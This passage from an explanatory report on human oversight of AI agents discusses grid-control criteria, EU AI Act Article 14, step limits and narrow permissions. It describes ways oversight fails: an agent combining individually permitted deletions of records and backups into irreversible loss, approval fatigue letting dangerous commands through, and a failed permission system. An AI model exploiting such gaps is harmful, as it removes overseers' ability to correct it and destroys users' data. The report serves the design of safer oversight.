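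For electricity grids, *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes three criteria for choosing the form of human control: how much information from different parts of the system the decision needs, how physically irreversible an error would be, and how long a person has to react. It excludes agents from the protection and frequency-control loops that respond within milliseconds to seconds, because equipment there has to behave predictably and engineers have to be able to test it fully before installing it. Over seconds to minutes, an agent may control voltage or schedule batteries within preset limits. When power stations are rescheduled during the day, a person approves the plan at specified points.

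Ghanem treats urgency as a reason to let the machine act, while Zhang and colleagues keep agents out of the most urgent decisions. The two positions are compatible if a simple, fixed program handles the fastest cases. For example, blocking an address after 100 failed logins does not require a language model.

Zhang and colleagues disagree with the Singapore Consensus about what record an agent needs before it gains autonomy. They want evidence from rare operating conditions, not accumulated hours of normal running. They also recommend that operators reassess the agent whenever its memory or tools change, since it is no longer the system the operators tested. At the highest levels of autonomy, they recommend regularly withdrawing the agent to check that staff can still take over in time. These proposals are untested, and the few existing prototypes in the energy sector have controlled only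 simulators.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. These people must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. They must also have a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system "to a halt in a safe state", in the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection company.

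artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives two starting dates. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices. The law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, extended the deadlines. The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to publish detailed requirements, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

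Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A recital in the Act's explanatory introduction comes closer to an action envelope. It calls for built-in constraints, where appropriate, "that cannot be overridden by the system itself", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

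Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, and a general coding agent is not high-risk just because it can delete files, so many software agents will fall outside it. For the agents it does cover, the stop button may be the hardest requirement to meet, because stopping an agent halfway through a task may leave its data in an unsafe state.

### What a reactor trip has that an agent lacks

Engineers can analyse a wrong reactor trip before the plant opens because the trip has one function, a known safe state and inputs that outsiders can't normally influence. A software agent can take an open-ended range of actions, often has no single safe state, and may receive inputs written by an attacker.

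An agent with 20 possible commands can produce about 10 trillion different ten-step sequences, even if each command has only one form. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents, unlike traditional automation, create new sequences of actions, and that errors can accumulate from step to step. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, a 100-step task has only a 37 per cent chance of being completed without an error.

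The proposed rules draw on a method from automated driving, in which designers define the conditions the system can handle, detect when it leaves them and then switch to a safe fallback. This method suits an agent that manages one well-understood database. It is much less useful against an attacker, because a malicious email can look like the ordinary emails the agent is supposed to handle.

### When harmless actions combine

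Judging actions one at a time can also miss harm from combining them. An agent might have permission to delete customer records because backups make this reversible, and to delete old backups because the live records still exist. If it does both, the records can't be recovered. Ghanem's rule could place each action at L3, and an envelope would forbid the combination only if the person who wrote it had thought of it.

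*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) proposes limiting how many steps an agent may take before a person intervenes. Developers can exclude actions that are dangerous in themselves, but they cannot list every dangerous situation in the outside world. If the evidence shows that all sequences of T − 1 steps carry very low risk, a regulator might allow T steps. The paper addresses existential risk, meaning human extinction or irreversible global catastrophe, but its argument also applies to smaller harms.

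The evidence would be hard to obtain because, with the 20 commands above, there are 512 billion nine-step sequences to consider before allowing ten steps. Length is also a crude measure, as Osogami partly acknowledges, because an agent can delete the records and their backups in two steps. A low limit would bring back frequent approval requests. An agent that takes 500 steps a day and stops after every ten would request approval 50 times a day. At about that many requests, Anthropic's testers were catching only one dangerous command in 20.

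Osogami's other condition seems more useful. Under it, an agent is not ready for deployment if its range of possible actions is so open that nobody can check whether each one is safe. Applied strictly, this would exclude any agent with an unrestricted command line.

Narrow permissions can restore a limit on harm without anyone examining every sequence of actions. An agent that cannot delete backups cannot complete a harmful pair of actions that includes deleting them, however many steps it takes. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) argue that an agent with more autonomy needs a smaller range of possible actions, because people have fewer chances to correct it. Another of their methods is to have the agent write drafts or pending records, which a person can change before they become final.

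The proposed rules rank an agent's powers in five levels: working only with text it is given, using local tools, reading outside sources, making reversible changes, and making changes that are hard to undo. This ranking places reading too low, since an agent that reads private data and can send messages may do more lasting harm than one that edits drafts.

The limit also depends on permissions working as intended, and those on OpenAI's package server did not.

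Zhang and colleagues object instead that an agent loses most of its value when some of its abilities are removed, because choosing the problem, gathering information, using tools, acting and learning from the result all depend on one another. They offer no measurements to support this, and it seems too strong as a general claim. An agent that finds the cause of a fault and drafts the repair saves an engineer work, even if the engineer has to apply the repair.
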